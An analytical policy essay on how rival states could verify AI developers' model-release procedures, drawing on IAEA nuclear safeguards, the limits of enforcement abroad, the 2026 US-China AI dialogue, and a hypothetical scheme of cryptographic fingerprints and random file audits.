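### What nuclear inspectors do

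The main precedent for inspecting sensitive work inside a state is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

Each state first declares its nuclear material and the design of the facilities that hold it. IAEA inspectors then make routine visits to count fuel, take samples, compare the results with the state's accounts, and check the seals and cameras they left behind. They are checking whether a significant amount of material is missing, which for plutonium the IAEA defines as 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb might require.

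Routine inspections of declared material can miss what a country doesn't declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had a secret weapons programme, part of it at a site where they had regularly checked declared material. An auditor who checks every launch on a developer's list is in much the same position, because the list may leave some out.

The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states can choose to adopt. States that adopt it must declare much more, including relevant research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice. Once at a site, they can ask to see another building there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. They can also wipe surfaces to check for traces of undeclared material.

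Under the protocol, a state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that could help someone build a weapon. The state might cover a machine, log off computers or remove papers from a desk. But inspectors must still be able to establish credibly that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. After the state decides what to hide, the IAEA decides whether it has seen enough to draw a conclusion. In 2004 Brazil, which has not adopted the protocol, hid its uranium centrifuges from inspectors behind panels, citing trade secrets. After months of argument, Brazil and the IAEA agreed on a way to verify the uranium without a full view of the machines.

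Managed access would suit an audit of a release gate. The developer could cover the passages on a model's design and training and let the inspector read the model's identifier, the test dates, the approvers' names and the launch time. If the developer covered too much for the inspector to tell whether the committee had seen the test results, she would report that she could not reach a conclusion.

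The IAEA can reduce routine inspections at some of a state's facilities, and rely more on random visits at short notice, once it has drawn the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. It can draw this conclusion if the state has both a full safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol in force and the agency finds no sign of diverted material or undeclared work. It has done so for more than 70 states and reconsiders the conclusion every year.

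The IAEA's practice is useful evidence on whether mature developers should get lighter audits. The agency visits a state less often only after the state has granted it wider access, and it keeps the right to return. A developer that offered good policies in exchange for giving auditors less access would be proposing the opposite.

### Complaints of unequal treatment

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. They do not have to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. Each has volunteered some civilian facilities, but the IAEA inspects only a few of these. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspections only of particular facilities and material.

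States without nuclear weapons have objected to unequal inspections since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was being negotiated. West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets while American competitors avoided inspection. President Johnson tried to reassure them in 1967 by offering to open US civilian facilities to inspectors. Brazil still declines to sign the Additional Protocol, partly because the nuclear powers have not disarmed.

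States have also disagreed about how much discretion inspectors should have. When the IAEA moved to plan its work around each state's circumstances, Russia and others objected in 2012 and afterwards that subjective judgements could be used against states for political reasons. A body that graded the maturity of AI developers in different countries would face the same objection. It could partly address this by publishing its criteria and giving every developer the same minimum audit.

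An exemption for the leading powers would do even more damage in AI, because most developers of the most capable models are in the United States and China. If a treaty exempted both countries, its inspectors would mainly audit companies that are not at the frontier.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Counting a stock of plutonium can show that some has been removed. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so a count would not reveal a theft or a secret launch. Auditors can count chips, but this would reveal almost nothing about a decision to release a model.

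Nuclear safeguards are checks on nuclear material and only indirectly cover how people make decisions. The IAEA's assessments of safety culture at nuclear facilities are closer to a governance audit. Scholefield and colleagues describe how its experts review documents and procedures on site and interview staff about their attitudes to safety and how the organisation communicates. But these assessments are separate from safeguards and take place at the state's request. The compulsory nuclear inspections are therefore less like an audit of how a developer decides whether to release a model than the voluntary ones are.

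Governments have not yet agreed on what AI developers must declare or how they must approve a launch. Nuclear inspectors know what material they are looking for, but an AI inspector, even with full access, would still need two governments to agree on what counts as a release, for example whether a preview for ten customers does.

Even with clear rules, inspectors depend on the state's cooperation. In 1992 the IAEA's samples contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. When the agency asked to inspect two more sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors could report the discrepancy to the UN Security Council, but they could not force their way in. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) expects similar reluctance over any arms-control treaty for AI, because states may fear both that others will cheat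 secretly and that inspections will expose their own secrets. It suggests that security protocols could partly ease the fear of exposure.

### What governments can do about developers abroad

The European Union's strongest leverage over a foreign developer is access to its market. Most providers outside the EU have to appoint a representative there before they offer a general-purpose model in the EU, which gives the Commission someone to contact. OpenAI and Anthropic also have European customers and Irish subsidiaries, so they have a lot to lose by ignoring a fine or a request for documents.

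Enforcing rules against a company with little presence in Europe can be much harder. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. Authorities in several other European countries had already fined it, with little effect.

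A regulator can instead try to shut the company out of its market. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot what personal data they collected. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, and the authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. Such an order pressures a company that wants Italian users, but it does not produce the information the authority asked for, and it can do little about model weights that people have already downloaded.

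The developer's home government may also take its side. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory towards American companies. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only since August 2026, and using its powers against an American developer could provoke tariffs that cost Europe more than the fine would bring in.

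Government institutes, which test models by consent, have even less leverage abroad. If a developer in San Francisco stopped cooperating, the UK's AI Security Institute could not order it to continue. The institute's joint tests with its US counterpart, such as those of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, covered the models but not the developers' governance. A developer willing to share a model for two weeks may be less willing to share its committee's minutes.

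Security clearances further limit who can carry out these audits. A government grants them after checking a person's background, usually prefers its own citizens, and does not have to recognise another country's clearance. Close allies have agreements on sharing secrets, so a British auditor might eventually see classified evidence in the United States, but no Chinese auditor will. A clearance also restricts what its holder can publish. An auditor might learn why a launch went ahead but be allowed to tell the public only that she had seen the evidence.

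### The US-China dialogue on AI

The United States and China, which have most of the leading AI developers, have begun to talk about AI risk, but not about audits. After a White House summit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use different names for the dialogue: "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one.

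On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release in the next round of their dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange is the part of the dialogue most relevant to audits, because two states cannot check each other's release procedures until they have some idea of what a good procedure contains. However, exchanging practices does not commit either state to follow them or to let anyone check whether it does.

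Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the wording that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only a more general appeal from Xi to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. An outsider would find the American version very difficult to verify because the evidence is inside military command systems.

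China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip technology days earlier. On the day of the meeting, Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

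As of 21 November, the two governments had a channel for incidents, a plan to compare testing methods and a reported understanding about military decisions. They had not announced a common release procedure or inspections. Trump's objection to global rules does not exclude a narrow bilateral deal, and he and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But a deal to verify the conduct of each other's developers would go far beyond anything they have announced.

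### Two rivals and one release procedure

Suppose that two rival states, A and B, agree on a release procedure. Before a developer may offer a model above a certain size to the public, a safety committee must see the results of agreed tests on the final version and approve that version. Each state wants proof that the other's developers comply, but neither will admit foreign staff to its data centres. Both states are in the same position, so this example follows only A's attempt to check B.

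A can track public launches by opening accounts with B's developers, or asking people in other countries to do so, and noting when each new model appears. It still needs to know whether each model was approved before its launch.

B's developers can prove this without revealing the approval. Before every launch, the developer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file containing the test results, the model's identifier, the committee's minutes and the approval, and sends A only the fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint, and if the developer later changes even one word, the file will no longer match it. If the contents are easy to guess, the developer first adds random text to the file so that A cannot find them by trying likely versions. If a model appears in public and A has received no fingerprint for it, A knows at once that something is wrong.

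A fingerprint shows whether a file has been changed, but not whether its contents are true or even relevant. So A picks some launches at random and asks to read their files. The developer's staff take the files to a neutral country, so B does not have to let anyone into a data centre. A's inspectors read them there in a closed room and make no copies. B may redact technical details, as under managed access. The inspectors check the fingerprint against a sealed full copy, using a computer that both sides have examined, and interview the people who signed the approval.

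A also wants to know whether the tested model is the one the public received. The file could include the tested version's answers to thousands of questions. A could then ask the public service some of those questions and compare the answers statistically, because a model may word its answer differently each time. This could expose a developer that launched a different version in a hurry, but it would not expose one that filed a safe model's test results together with answers from the model it meant to launch.

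Suppose A reads the files of three of B's 12 launches each year, chosen by the lottery described earlier. If one launch a year breaks the procedure and its file would show this, A has a 25% chance of finding it each year and a 68% chance of finding at least one over four years. If A initially saw a 30% chance that B tolerates one bad launch a year, four years without finding one would lower that to about 12%.

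That calculation assumes that only the developer might cheat. The main difference from an audit inside one country is that B's government might help forge the files. If forgery meant that A recognised only half of the bad files it read, four clean years would reduce its suspicion to about 20%. Reading six files a year would bring the figure back to about 12%, but A would see twice as many of B's records.

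Country B's own regulator can inspect the data centres and send country A a report. A will give the report little weight, but should still ask for a fingerprint of each report before choosing which launches to examine. If a file from the developer contradicts the regulator's report, A has found either a mistake or a lie.

Country A will probably learn less than it wants from interviewing committee members from country B. A member may have to answer to her employer and her government when she gets home, so she is unlikely to tell a foreign official that a manager forced her to approve a launch. A would learn whether she knew the test results and could explain the decision, which is useful, but not whether she was free to refuse.

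Models that state B's developers use only internally are the largest gap. State A cannot see those launches, and they may use too few chips to show up in a chip count. The two states could exchange lists of internal launches, but A would have to take B's list largely on trust. They would do better to limit the agreement to public releases at first than to claim it covers everything.

They would also need a procedure for launches without a fingerprint, since some fingerprints will be missing because of clerical errors. A could ask B about such a launch through an incident channel like the one the United States and China have agreed to set up. B would have a few days to reply, and A would have the right to read the file. If B refused, A could publicize the refusal, restrict trade or leave the agreement.

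Rivals have accepted more than this. Since 1991, Argentina and Brazil have run a joint nuclear agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Before the inspections began, both countries had moved from military to civilian rule and their presidents had visited each other's nuclear facilities, so some trust already existed. Without such trust, A and B could each confirm that the other's public launches had earlier approvals on file and that a random sample of those files looked genuine. This may be enough if a single improper launch would bring little advantage, but neither state should rely on it if one secret system could decide the rivalry.
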